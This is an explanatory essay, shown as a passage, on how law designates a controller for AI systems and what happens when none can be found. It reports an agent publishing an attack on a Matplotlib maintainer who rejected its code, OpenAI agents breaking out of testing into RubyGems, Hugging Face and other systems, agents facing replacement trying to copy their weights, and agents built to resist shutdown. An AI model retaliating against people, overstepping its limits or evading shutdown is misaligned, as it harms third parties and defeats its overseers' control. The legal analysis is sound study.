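# Who must control an advanced AI system: legal designation of the controller and the problem of systems with none

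## What is the controller of an AI system, and why does the law need one?

The controller of an AI system is the person or organisation that the law requires to direct the system, supervise it and be able to stop it. Data protection law uses the term more narrowly, for whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and the controller's duties under that law concern only that data.

The law needs a controller because its orders and penalties work on people and organisations. A court can order a company to pay, a regulator can fine it, and a prosecutor can charge its directors, but none of these measures has any effect on a computer program. When an AI system causes harm, or is about to, somebody has to receive the order and carry it out. Usually there is somebody who can. A hospital that runs diagnostic software, for example, has a name, an address, a budget and a way to turn the software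 off. It is harder to find such a person or organisation for systems that several companies build in pieces, that anyone may copy, and that act for hours or days with nobody watching.

### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its developer trains it by passing data through it and adjusting the numbers inside, called weights, until the outputs improve. In practice, the model is a file of these weights, which anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. An AI system combines one or more models with the parts that make them usable, such as a user interface or a content filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement of research aims, makes the same distinction between model and system.

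Few organisations can afford to train the largest models from scratch. Many more fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task or style. Fine-tuning is the most common way for someone other than the developer to change how a model behaves.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and let customers send requests to the model. It can then refuse a customer or withdraw the model. If it instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, others can use and modify the model as they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, found misuse of open-weight models particularly hard to prevent and trace.

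An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of booking a holiday. A person tells the agent what they want and their budget. The agent splits the job into parts, searches for rooms, may negotiate with the hotel's own agent, pays, and puts the boarding passes in a digital wallet. A language model can do this because ordinary software around it, known as scaffolding, connects it to browsers, payment services and other programs.

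*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of autonomy. The human user keeps goal autonomy, the choice of what to aim at, while the agent gets solution autonomy, the choice of how to get there, including which other AI systems to use. So the person who sets an agent to work knows what they asked for but may know little about how the agent will do it. Reed and colleagues think it is too reassuring to compare the agent to an employee, for whom an employer has always had to answer. An agent may mistake correlation for cause or run risks its user would never have run, and its own explanation of a decision is not a reliable record of how it reached that decision.

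### Five companies and one agent

Suppose company A trains a model and publishes the weights. Company B downloads them, fine-tunes the model for commercial negotiation and publishes the modified version. Company C builds an agent on B's version and sells it. Company D, a wholesaler, buys the agent and uses it to order stock. Company E rents D the computers that run the agent.

A is the developer, B is a modifier, C is an application developer, and E is the host. D is the deployer, because it puts the agent to use under its own authority, and the employee at D who types in the instructions is a user. Sources use these labels differently. Reed and colleagues call firms in the position of B and C deployers and call D the user, while the European Union's AI Act treats D as the deployer. The agent can also affect someone who had no say in any of this, such as a supplier it deceives about a competing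 offer.

Several organisations are commonly involved in building and running a single AI system. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) describes a customer service chatbot whose underlying model comes from one organisation and runs on another's machines. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, lists model providers, model adapters, application developers and hosting services among the roles in open-weight AI, and observes that discussion usually focuses on model providers and overlooks the others. The Law Commission describes a longer chain behind a medical diagnostic tool, made up of a healthcare provider, the contractor it hires, the developer of the base model, a firm that prepares data and another that writes the surrounding software. It adds that these firms may be in several countries.

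Knowledge is scattered along this chain. A knows where its model tends to fail but not what D will do with it. D knows what it wants the agent for but may never have heard of the failures A found in testing. C, which fits the product to the setting where harm would happen, is often smaller and less technically able than A. Commercial secrecy causes some of this ignorance, but some would remain even if the firms shared everything they knew, because certain faults arise only when the components are combined. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party controls the whole chain, and that placing every duty on one party would make it answer for things it could neither know nor change.

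### Control, accountability and liability

People often say that someone is "responsible" for an AI system, and the word covers at least three different things.

Control is the power and the duty to direct the system and to stop it. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a person lacks control if they lack the authority to halt an action, access to what the system is doing, tools to change it, or time to intervene. An employee of D who first reads the agent's log the next morning had no control over what the agent did at three o'clock, even if they have full authority and excellent tools.

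*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor must explain itself to the forum, which then passes judgement. On this view, anyone asking whether D is accountable must specify to whom, for which conduct and with what consequences.

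Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Under negligence law, a person must pay if they failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm of a kind they could have foreseen. Under strict liability, they must pay even if they were careful. Legislators reserve strict liability mostly for dangerous activities and defective products.

A person can have any one of these without the full set:

- **Control without liability.** The healthcare provider in the Law Commission's example can stop using the diagnostic tool on any day it likes. If the tool misses a tumour, a patient may still fail to show negligence, because the provider used the tool as intended and acted reasonably. It may have to explain itself in court and then owe nothing.
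- **Accountability without control.** British financial regulation makes named senior managers answer to the regulator for their part of the business. If a bank buys in an agent and the fault lies in a model that another firm trained, the manager has to account for something out of reach. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the bad version of this, in which the visible human operator absorbs the blame while effective control lies elsewhere.
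- **Liability without control.** When a self-driving car injures someone in Britain, the insurer compensates the victim first and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer or software developer, as Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think tank's policy brief, explains. The insurer never drove the car, designed it or did anything wrong.

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that if people were liable only for what they control, operators could escape liability by failing to control the programs they run. D would be better off legally if it gave its agent a vague instruction and did not monitor it. The definition of a controller therefore includes a duty to be *able* to stop the system. A controller who lets that ability lapse breaches the duty, even if nothing has gone wrong.

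### Why the AI system cannot carry the duties itself

A legal person is a human being or organisation that can hold rights and duties. The Law Commission describes legal personality as a bundle that commonly includes the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Like an AI system, a company is not human, but statute gives it this bundle. A company also has a registered name, its own assets, and directors whose identity the public can look up.

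No AI system has legal personality at present, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. D's agent may hold the password to a bank account, but the money in the account belongs to D. A supplier who wanted to bring a claim against the agent would have no defendant to name or serve with papers. Even if a court did rule against the agent, the agent could not pay damages or go to jail. Critics cited in Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* point out that any penalty would fall on a human owner or an insurer anyway. Some scholars propose giving certain systems legal personality, but no country's law currently does so.

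An AI's lack of legal personality has a second effect. An employer normally pays for the wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and it requires an employee who has committed a wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and industry figures that publishes statements on how English law treats new technology, addressed this in its statement on AI harms, which Freshfields, a law firm, dates to 7 July 2026. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the result: because an AI is not a legal person, no one can be vicariously liable for what it does. Suppose D, which would pay if its clerk lied to a supplier, replaces the clerk with an agent that produces the same false statement. The supplier can no longer rely on vicarious liability for the clerk's lie, and must find a failing by D itself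 or by a human who works there. English product liability would not help much either, as it probably does not cover pure software.

The Taskforce holds that existing English law can deal with AI harms without a special regime. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, quotes its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for a system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The main question is how many harms fall within that exception. The Law Commission considers a case in which a household robot injures an infant, for reasons no one can reconstruct, after an enormous number of tests without any such accident. Foreseeability is the smaller obstacle for the parents, because even a very unlikely injury can count as foreseeable when a robot shares a room with a child. Their claim may still fail because the makers breached no duty if they took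 every reasonable precaution. A is even less likely to be liable, since the Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model will mostly not be liable for uses that were unforeseeable.

The Law Commission rightly adds that a loss for which no one pays is not a scandal in itself, since much of the harm that people do to each other also goes uncompensated. But the Taskforce's confidence is about who pays afterwards, and it assumes that the victim can identify the defendants and bring them to court. A judgement against D next year does not stop an agent that is running tonight. The law can get that agent stopped only if it has already designated someone to do it.

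### The four conditions

A controller is of use only if four things are true of it.

The law must say in advance which of A to E is the controller and so holds the duty, so that no one needs a lawsuit to find out. The Law Commission says it is "presently unclear" what duties each party in such a chain owes.

Outsiders must be able to find the controller. A supplier deceived by an AI agent may not know that it was dealing with an agent at all, let alone whose. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that the identity and registration systems that markets rely on for humans do not yet exist for AI agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an agent's owner may have died or may hide behind shell companies.

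The controller must have the authority, access, tools and time to stop the system. The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility among its ten principles, alongside traceable identity and human oversight.

The controller must also be able to pay damages. Limited liability means that a company's owners normally lose no more than they put in, so a victim who wins a judgement against a company with no money collects nothing. If the company is also uninsured, the Law Commission expects victims to go without help or to need it from the state.

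Which of the five the law names depends on the statute. On the other three conditions, they compare roughly like this:

| Company | Can outsiders find it? | Can it stop D's agent? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Yes, if it released the weights under its own name | No; it cannot recall the copies | Probably, if it is large |
| B, modifier | Perhaps not; it may publish under a pseudonym | No, for the same reason as A | Often not |
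| C, seller of the agent | D can; a stranger may not know whose product it is | Only if the agent still depends on C's servers | Up to its assets and insurance |
| D, deployer | Only if the agent's messages carry D's name | Yes, if someone is watching and the off switch works | Up to its assets and insurance |
| E, host | Sometimes, through the network address | Yes, if it knows which machines to shut off | Probably, if it is a large cloud company |

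## How can an AI system end up with no accountable controller?

If D's agent deceived a supplier, a patient lawyer could probably work through the five companies and find one that the law can reach. When a system has no controller, that search fails. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson and the economist Tyler Cowen call such an agent "untethered" because nobody has a practical way to trace its actions back to a person or organisation that must answer for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which also uses the image of a tether, points out that if an untethered agent earns money or produces something valuable, nobody clearly owns the result.

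An AI system can end up with no accountable controller in five ways. The controller may exist but stay hidden, or so many parties may share responsibility that none holds enough of it. The controller may die, dissolve or abandon the system. Someone may build the system so that nobody can control it, or a copy may run where its owner cannot reach it. Some of these have already happened, and others are only feared so far.

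### The controller exists, but outsiders cannot identify it

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the code library Matplotlib, turned down a contribution from an AI agent. The agent then researched him and published an article attacking him. It ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets anyone run an agent on their own machine. According to Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and told him that it had acted on its own, with little oversight. So the agent had a controller, presumably one who could switch it off, but it did not meet the condition that outsiders can find the controller, which left Shambaugh with nobody to sue.

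In 2026 the same thing happened on a larger scale. On 11 May, agents began flooding RubyGems, a public registry of Ruby code, with malicious packages, and the registry stopped accepting new users for several days. At the time, Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reported it as an attack on the registry's engineers and staff. Four months later the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit, published a report tracing the agents to OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author. The agents had also fetched 49 of the same files as agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki, and OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

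OpenAI then confirmed that the RubyGems agents were also its own. In its statement, it described them as carrying out "benign tasks" and retrieving public information, but did not accept liability for what they did.

The Nightingale Collective said that, as far as it understood, OpenAI had never told RubyGems about the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations and thinks both are bad. Either OpenAI still could not tell from its own logs that it had attacked RubyGems, or it knew and chose not to get in touch. If it could not tell, it was not supervising its agents well enough to know what they had done. If it knew, RubyGems could identify the controller only if OpenAI chose to disclose the attack.

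Two more incidents followed in the summer. One, on 18 June, involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only on 10 September. The other was the attack of 11–13 July on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and, as Scientific American reported, attributed it to an autonomous agent, but did not know whose it was. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July that the agent was its own. Willison, working from a video account of the events, writes that OpenAI found out when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. Over a week later, a second company, Modal Labs, said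 that OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems as well, and Fortune (2026) reported that the attack extended further still.

| Incident | Began | What ended the delay | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 11 May | Outside researchers named OpenAI on 11 September | 123 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September | 84 |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July | 9 |

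The three delays measure slightly different things. The Hugging Face delay ends when the controller itself worked out what had happened, while the RubyGems delay ends when outsiders did. The starting dates are also slightly uncertain. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* dates the first RubyGems uploads to 5 May, which would add six days to that delay.

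In the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents a controller existed all along, and OpenAI's confirmation means that the same was true at RubyGems. The problem in all three was slow attribution, though the victims could not have told at the time whether a controller existed. The evidence that finally connected agent and company was also rather fragile. The RubyGems researchers relied on clues that the agents happened to leave, such as the signature "oai", and an agent whose operator wanted to stay hidden would be unlikely to leave that one.

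Even a known controller may be impossible to hold accountable. Pearson and Cowen mention an agent whose creator is based in a country such as North Korea, where a foreign court's orders have no effect.

### Responsibility is spread too thin

In other cases the companies are all known, but none of them has enough control or knowledge to answer for the result. Srinivasan (2026) argues that current legal frameworks for AI agents assume a single agent with a developer, a deployer and a user, at least one of whom will be liable. But OpenAI and Google already publish tools for combining agents from different providers into what Google calls a "team of specialists".

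Suppose that D's purchasing agent passes a search to a second company's agent and a negotiation to a third company's, and the supplier ends up deceived. Each company may be able to show that its own agent behaved much as designed and that the false statement came from the way the three agents interacted. This puts two conditions in doubt, because the law has not said which company holds the controller's duties, and no company can stop the whole system when each can switch off only its own agent.

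The same difficulty can arise with one agent and one user. *Acting with AI* (2026) observes that the path to a harm may be "neither fully chosen by the user nor specifically foreseen by the developer". It proposes examining how the person and the system worked together. If the person used the system as a tool, the ordinary law on defective products and missing warnings applies. If the two planned the work together, the paper would use the courts' test for how far a client controls an independent contractor. It treats autonomous drift, in which the system departs from the plan, as a separate type.

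Pearson and Cowen think that sometimes no one may be at fault. Thousands of people run OpenClaw agents, and most set them up in much the same way, with a level of care that society has so far accepted as reasonable, at least by not objecting. If one of these agents does something terrible, its owner was no more careless than the others, and Pearson and Cowen ask whether luck alone should decide who is liable. They cite David Vladeck, who argued more than a decade ago that a few accidents will not be fairly attributable to any defect in design, manufacture or programming. The case resembles the Law Commission's household robot, except that there may be thousands of owners and no maker who sold them anything.

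Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, describes an extreme version in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). In it, agents report to other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody can connect cause and effect and none of the agents has a relationship with any human. He accepts that the traditional rule is simple: if someone's agent makes another agent, that person is still responsible. The rule works for two layers or two thousand if somebody kept records, but without them the claimant cannot prove whose agent started the chain. Some deployments already combine several companies' agents. Weinstock and his colleagues expect the thousand-layer version in the future, but he gives no actual example of it.

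### The controller dies, dissolves or walks away

A person or company may create an agent, intend to monitor it, and then die or disappear. Suppose that company D goes bankrupt in March, having paid company E for computing power until December. The agent can go on ordering stock all summer. Anyone who looks can find D's name on the contract, but nobody at D is left to switch the agent off, and there is no money to pay the suppliers. E could shut down the machines, but it sees only a customer whose account is in order.

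The owner may also lose interest. Weinstock's colleague Jonathan Zittrain calls some agents "set it and forget it". They keep running after their task is over, and Weinstock compares them to stray dogs. Their owners may be alive and solvent but unaware that the agents still exist.

A shell company produces a similar result without anyone leaving. Pearson and Cowen describe a company that formally owns an agent and is easy to trace, but offers no real defendant and has no assets. The law has named a controller on paper, but that controller can't pay and, if it has no staff, quite possibly can't stop the agent either.

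Pearson and Cowen say that people already set agents free on purpose. They present the death of an owner and the disappearance of a company as possibilities, but both seem close to certain given enough agents and enough time, since people die and companies fail at a steady rate. The law on abandoned ships and radioactive sources suggests who might then step in.

### Someone builds the system so that nobody can control it

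Some people want an agent they cannot switch off. According to Pearson and Cowen, platforms already let customers create agents that keep no activity logs, have no kill switch, hold cryptocurrency, and can duplicate themselves when someone tries to stop them. Such an agent has no accountable controller because its builder has deliberately removed the power to stop it.

The most useful court decisions on this concern cryptocurrency software, which is much simpler than an AI agent. Two American cases reached opposite results.

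Tornado Cash was a service that mixed many people's cryptocurrency together to hide whose coins had gone where. It ran on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers keep in identical copies. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to change the main programs, in a procedure with more than a thousand volunteers, and after that nobody could alter or remove them. In 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars. Six users sued the Treasury over the listing.

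The statute behind the sanctions lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided on 26 November 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable programs were not property. Owning something includes being able to keep other people from using it, and nobody could keep anyone from using these programs. The judges also noted that, despite the sanctions, the programs remained available to anyone with an internet connection. They accepted that this left a gap in the statute and said that filling it was up to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

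The Ooki DAO case began with bZeroX, a company whose software let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In 2021 its founders transferred control of the software to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members hold digital tokens and use them to vote on how to run a piece of software. One founder said that when regulators asked the company to comply, it would be unable to, because it would have given everything to the community.

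The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, sued the DAO anyway. The judge held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which under California law is a group of people joined for a common purpose. Others can sue such a group even if it has never registered. The CFTC delivered the court papers through the chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website, and the judge also ordered the agency to serve the two founders because they held tokens. Nobody defended the case. On 8 June 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website taken down.

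The cases differed in both the legal question and the facts. The Treasury had to identify something that somebody owned, while the CFTC had to identify a person or group that had done something. Ooki's token holders could still vote to change the software, so control had passed from a company to them, but nobody could control Tornado Cash's main programs any longer. A developer who tries to escape the law by sharing control therefore runs a real risk of making every participant part of the defendant, whereas one who makes control impossible may put the software itself beyond the law's reach.

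The Ooki judgment has limited authority because it was a default judgment. The CFTC won because no defendant appeared, although outside groups did argue against its way of suing. Winning also did not guarantee payment, because many token holders are known only by pseudonyms. The Fifth Circuit's ruling protected the Tornado Cash software but not its developers. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two other charges.

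Running with nobody in charge would be harder for an AI agent than for Tornado Cash. A smart contract is a small program that thousands of computers routinely run, while a capable AI model needs expensive hardware that someone owns. As long as an agent runs on rented computers, the host can cut it off even if the builder cannot.

### A copy runs outside its owner's reach

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, but this usually does not leave the system without a controller, because whoever runs a copy becomes its controller. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* gives the example of an open model that thousands of developers copy and modify. Responsibility is diffuse because no single organisation maintains every version, but the original creator could still be liable for intentionally sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness.

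An AI system that copies itself may create a copy that nobody is running. An agent that obtained its own model's weights, and rented or broke into a suitable computer, could in principle start a second copy there. The company responsible for the original agent could then shut down every machine it owns without affecting the copy. The company would still exist, its name would be public and it might well have the money to pay damages, so it would fall short as an accountable controller only because it could not stop the copy. If the copy later changed so much that nobody could tell where it came from, the company could no longer be identified as its source either.

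The evidence of AI systems trying to copy themselves comes from tests. Pearson and Cowen cite findings from late 2024 by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which agents that faced replacement occasionally tried to copy their weights onto new servers. The accounts of the 2026 incidents describe agents that left a closed environment and entered other companies' systems, but not a model that set up a lasting copy of itself elsewhere.

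Pearson and Cowen add a reason the problem could get worse once it began. If some escaped agents are better than others at detecting or avoiding a shutdown, they will be the ones left to make copies and train successors, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. This depends on escaped agents being able to reproduce, and nobody has yet shown that they can do so in the wild.

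### What remains of a legal claim

Suppose that the victim has searched and found nobody. Shruti Rajagopalan, a senior research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, asked what existing law would still offer, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. She sorts deployments into three categories:

1. One firm builds and deploys the agent, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case.
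2. The developer and the deployer are separate but known, like A and D.
3. Nobody can identify a developer or a deployer.

She then tests five liability doctrines on each category. All five fail in the third, at different points but for the same reason, which is that there is no one to bear the responsibility. The ordinary content of the doctrines makes it fairly easy to see why:

- Agency law makes a principal answer for someone who acts on their behalf, so the claimant has to show on whose behalf the AI agent was acting.
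- Products liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for a defective product, so the claimant has to know who made or sold it.
- Enterprise liability puts the cost of accidents on the business whose activity causes them, which requires a business.
- Negligence requires a particular person who owed the victim a duty of care and breached it.
- Strict liability still requires somebody who kept the dangerous thing or carried on the dangerous activity.

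Strict liability does not help a victim who does not know who made the system. It would help the parents of the injured infant in the Law Commission's example, because they know who made the robot but cannot show that the maker was careless.

Rajagopalan also denies that making the agent a legal person would fix this. With personhood alone, she argues, a lawsuit could name the agent as defendant, but the agent would have no representative and no assets, and there would be no way to stop the harm. Her examples of nonhuman legal persons, which range from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, have all acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. She instead proposes six requirements, starting with registration, that would make a human accountable again.

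Liability rules fail in the third category, as one might expect, because it is defined by having nobody to hold liable. The test is still useful because it shows that a victim in this category would be no better off if a legislature lowered the standard of proof, extended products liability to software or abolished the need to show fault.

How people classify a case also depends on what they know at the time. In June 2026 the maintainers of RubyGems had good reason to think they were in the third category, but in September it emerged that they had been in the first from the start.

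### Danger as well as ownership

Rajagopalan's categories do not measure how much damage an agent can do, and an ownerless agent that gives bad cooking advice does little harm. Weinstock, Zittrain and Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also sort AI systems by danger. Their "canine agentic framework" draws on medieval English animal law, which regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and set out to kill wolves. A person bitten by a dog could look for an owner to sue, but wolves had no owners.

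The framework asks how dangerous a system is and how "domesticated" it is, meaning roughly whether there is a person or organisation that controls it and can answer for it. This gives four types:

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong advice about the law | Fox: an open model with thousands of modified versions, some of which give bad coding advice |
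| More dangerous | Pit bull: a system that decides which emergency patients come first | Wolf: an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets and has no clear owner |

An agent's place in the table can change. Weinstock says access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, so giving a fox a wallet could make it a wolf. He and his colleagues want rules that keep wolves, the dangerous ownerless agents, away from anything important, though they do not necessarily want to eliminate them. For example, a bank's website could turn away any agent without a digital collar that identifies its owner.

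The framework is easy to remember and directs attention to the systems that matter most. But "domesticated" covers both whether anyone can control the system and whether anyone can be held accountable for it, and the group's own examples show that these questions can have different answers. Weinstock classes the Matplotlib agent as a fox because it was no longer controllable and had no owner, yet the person behind it wrote to Shambaugh. Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario, since the agents surprised their creators. Pearson and Cowen use the same attack to illustrate a *short* tether. They reason that Hugging Face would have had a clear target if it had wanted to sue, because OpenAI created the models, removed their safety guardrails for testing and ran the test. Both descriptions are fair, since OpenAI had lost control of what its agents were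 doing but was still accountable for them.

### Will there usually be a company to sue?

Many of these scenarios are imaginary, and some lawyers think that in practice a company will nearly always be behind the harm. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October 2026, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." He thinks negligence, product liability and the Commission's rules against unfair and deceptive practices all offer a starting point (Keith, 2026, in *Panel*).

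*Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and *Mobley v Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that the seller of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent. The paper adds that, because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published, deployers know or ought to know that this kind of harm can occur. If so, each new published incident narrows the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's exception for unforeseeable acts.

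*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) gives a theoretical version of the same reply. Courts cannot look inside a defendant's mind, so they infer intention from conduct, and they attribute intentions even to companies, which have no minds. They can treat an AI agent's conduct the same way and attribute it to the developer, deployer, integrator or user, without deciding whether the machine really intended anything. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, Gervais and Nay would have courts consider how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design invited trust, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting was. On this view, an agent's autonomy alone does not create a gap in responsibility. Mint's *Agentic AI can run amok* goes further and raises the concern that existing doctrine may reach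 too broadly, though it too calls for records of who deployed which agents.

The reply fits what happened in 2026 rather well, since OpenAI, the company behind both the RubyGems and the Hugging Face attacks, is easy to sue. This pattern may well continue for a while, because the few organisations that can afford to train the most capable models also run the computers those models use if they keep the weights private. It should weaken as open-weight models improve, and the October panel itself warned that liability is harder to establish once several parties have modified an open model.

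Gervais and Nay also attribute an agent's conduct to *identifiable* people and organisations, but their theory offers no way to identify them. In June 2026, a court willing to hold OpenAI responsible for the attack on RubyGems would have had no reason to suspect OpenAI.

The share of AI harm that has no identifiable controller is unknown, and the solved cases are a poor guide to it because they include only incidents that somebody managed to trace. An untraced attack by an AI agent will probably be recorded as ordinary anonymous crime, as the one on RubyGems might have been without the Nightingale Collective. Willison asks how many more such incidents are waiting to be discovered.

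## By what test can a law pick out the controller?

A legislature can designate a controller in two ways. It can describe a relationship to the AI system, such as using it or profiting from it, and leave courts and regulators to work out who fits the description. Or it can forbid anyone to run the system until a particular person has accepted responsibility for it. European data protection law, a draft regulation from the European Parliament and a United Nations model law on contracts each describe a different relationship. British law on self-driving vehicles requires somebody to accept responsibility in advance.

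### Whoever decides why and how

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, puts most of its duties on the controller, meaning whoever "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. Anyone who handles the data only on the controller's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. The test is who actually decides, so a company that makes its own decisions about the data is a controller even if its contract calls it a processor.

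D's agent processes personal data whenever it writes to a named sales manager at a supplier. D is the controller because it decided why to do this (to order stock) and how (by buying this agent). The agent may have picked the sales manager and worded the message by itself, but Reed and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because a company that deploys an agent able to decide purposes and means has itself made a decision about them. The Dutch data protection regulator reasoned similarly about the tax authority's scoring system, which had marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the regulator held that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

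Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice made it much easier to count as a joint controller. One concerned Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German education company with a Facebook fan page. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. Neither Facebook nor the company told visitors about the cookies. In November 2011 the regional data protection authority ordered the company to take the page down. The company replied that it had no influence over what Facebook did with the data. In June 2018 the Court ruled that the company was a controller jointly with Facebook. The company had helped decide the purposes and means of the processing by setting up the page and choosing which kinds of visitor it wanted statistics about, even though it never saw the personal data. The Court added that joint responsibility need not be equal.

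A year later the Court set a limit. Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it or had an account. The shop was a joint controller for collecting the data and passing them on, because it had chosen to embed the button and hoped to gain publicity from it. It was not a controller for anything Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it had no say in that. Courts therefore have to apply the definition to each operation separately. If D's agent passes the sales manager's details to another company's agent, D may be responsible for passing them on but not for what the other company later does with them for its own purposes.

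Both rulings added a second controller where the first was already obvious. On a public blockchain there may be no obvious controller, since anyone can add an entry and nobody can delete one. In 2018 the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, took the view that people who write personal data to a blockchain for business purposes are controllers, while the "miners" who only validate entries are not. This identifies a controller, but one who cannot erase the entry afterwards, even though the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased. Where the definition does not lead to a suitable controller, regulators have advised creating one. In draft guidelines of April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, encouraged the people running such a network to set up a consortium or other legal body to act as controller.

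### Whoever controls the risk and benefits from it

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a liability regime for AI. It attached a draft regulation that made two kinds of operator liable. A frontend operator was anyone who "exercises a degree of control over a risk" connected with the system's operation and benefits from it. A backend operator was anyone who, "on a continuous basis", defines the features of the technology and provides data and an essential support service. For example, a shop that sends out a delivery robot would be its frontend operator, and a firm that supplies the robot's maps and updates its navigation software every week would be its backend operator.

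Under the draft, operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. If there were several operators, they would have been jointly and severally liable, so the victim could have claimed the whole sum from any one of them, who could then have recovered the others' shares. Frontend operators of high-risk systems would have had to insure themselves. If an outsider tampered with a system that was not high-risk and was untraceable or had no money, the system's operator would still have had to pay.

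Requiring a benefit places the cost of accidents on whoever gains from the activity, which seems fair, but it can miss people who release agents as an experiment, as a joke or on principle. It is unclear what the person behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh gained, and that person's lawyer would have argued that they gained nothing.

The Parliament's definitions never became law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a narrower directive that would have kept liability based on fault and made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and to show that the fault caused the harm. It left out the frontend and backend operators and borrowed the categories of provider and user from the proposed AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

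### Whoever uses the system

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes that countries can copy into their own law. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, covers contracts that software makes or performs. The parties may agree on who is treated as having taken the software's actions. If they have not, the Model Law attributes an action to the person who "uses the system for that purpose".

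Suppose D's agent normally orders 200 crates of lemons a week and one night orders 200,000. The order is D's, because D uses the agent to order stock. But Reed and colleagues note that the user is not responsible if the other side knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A supplier who has sold D lemons for years should probably have suspected a mistake and telephoned to check.

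The rule can be short because it settles very little. It does not require D to supervise the agent or be able to stop it, and it gives people outside the contract no claim. A model law also binds nobody until a country enacts it.

### Whoever has accepted responsibility in advance

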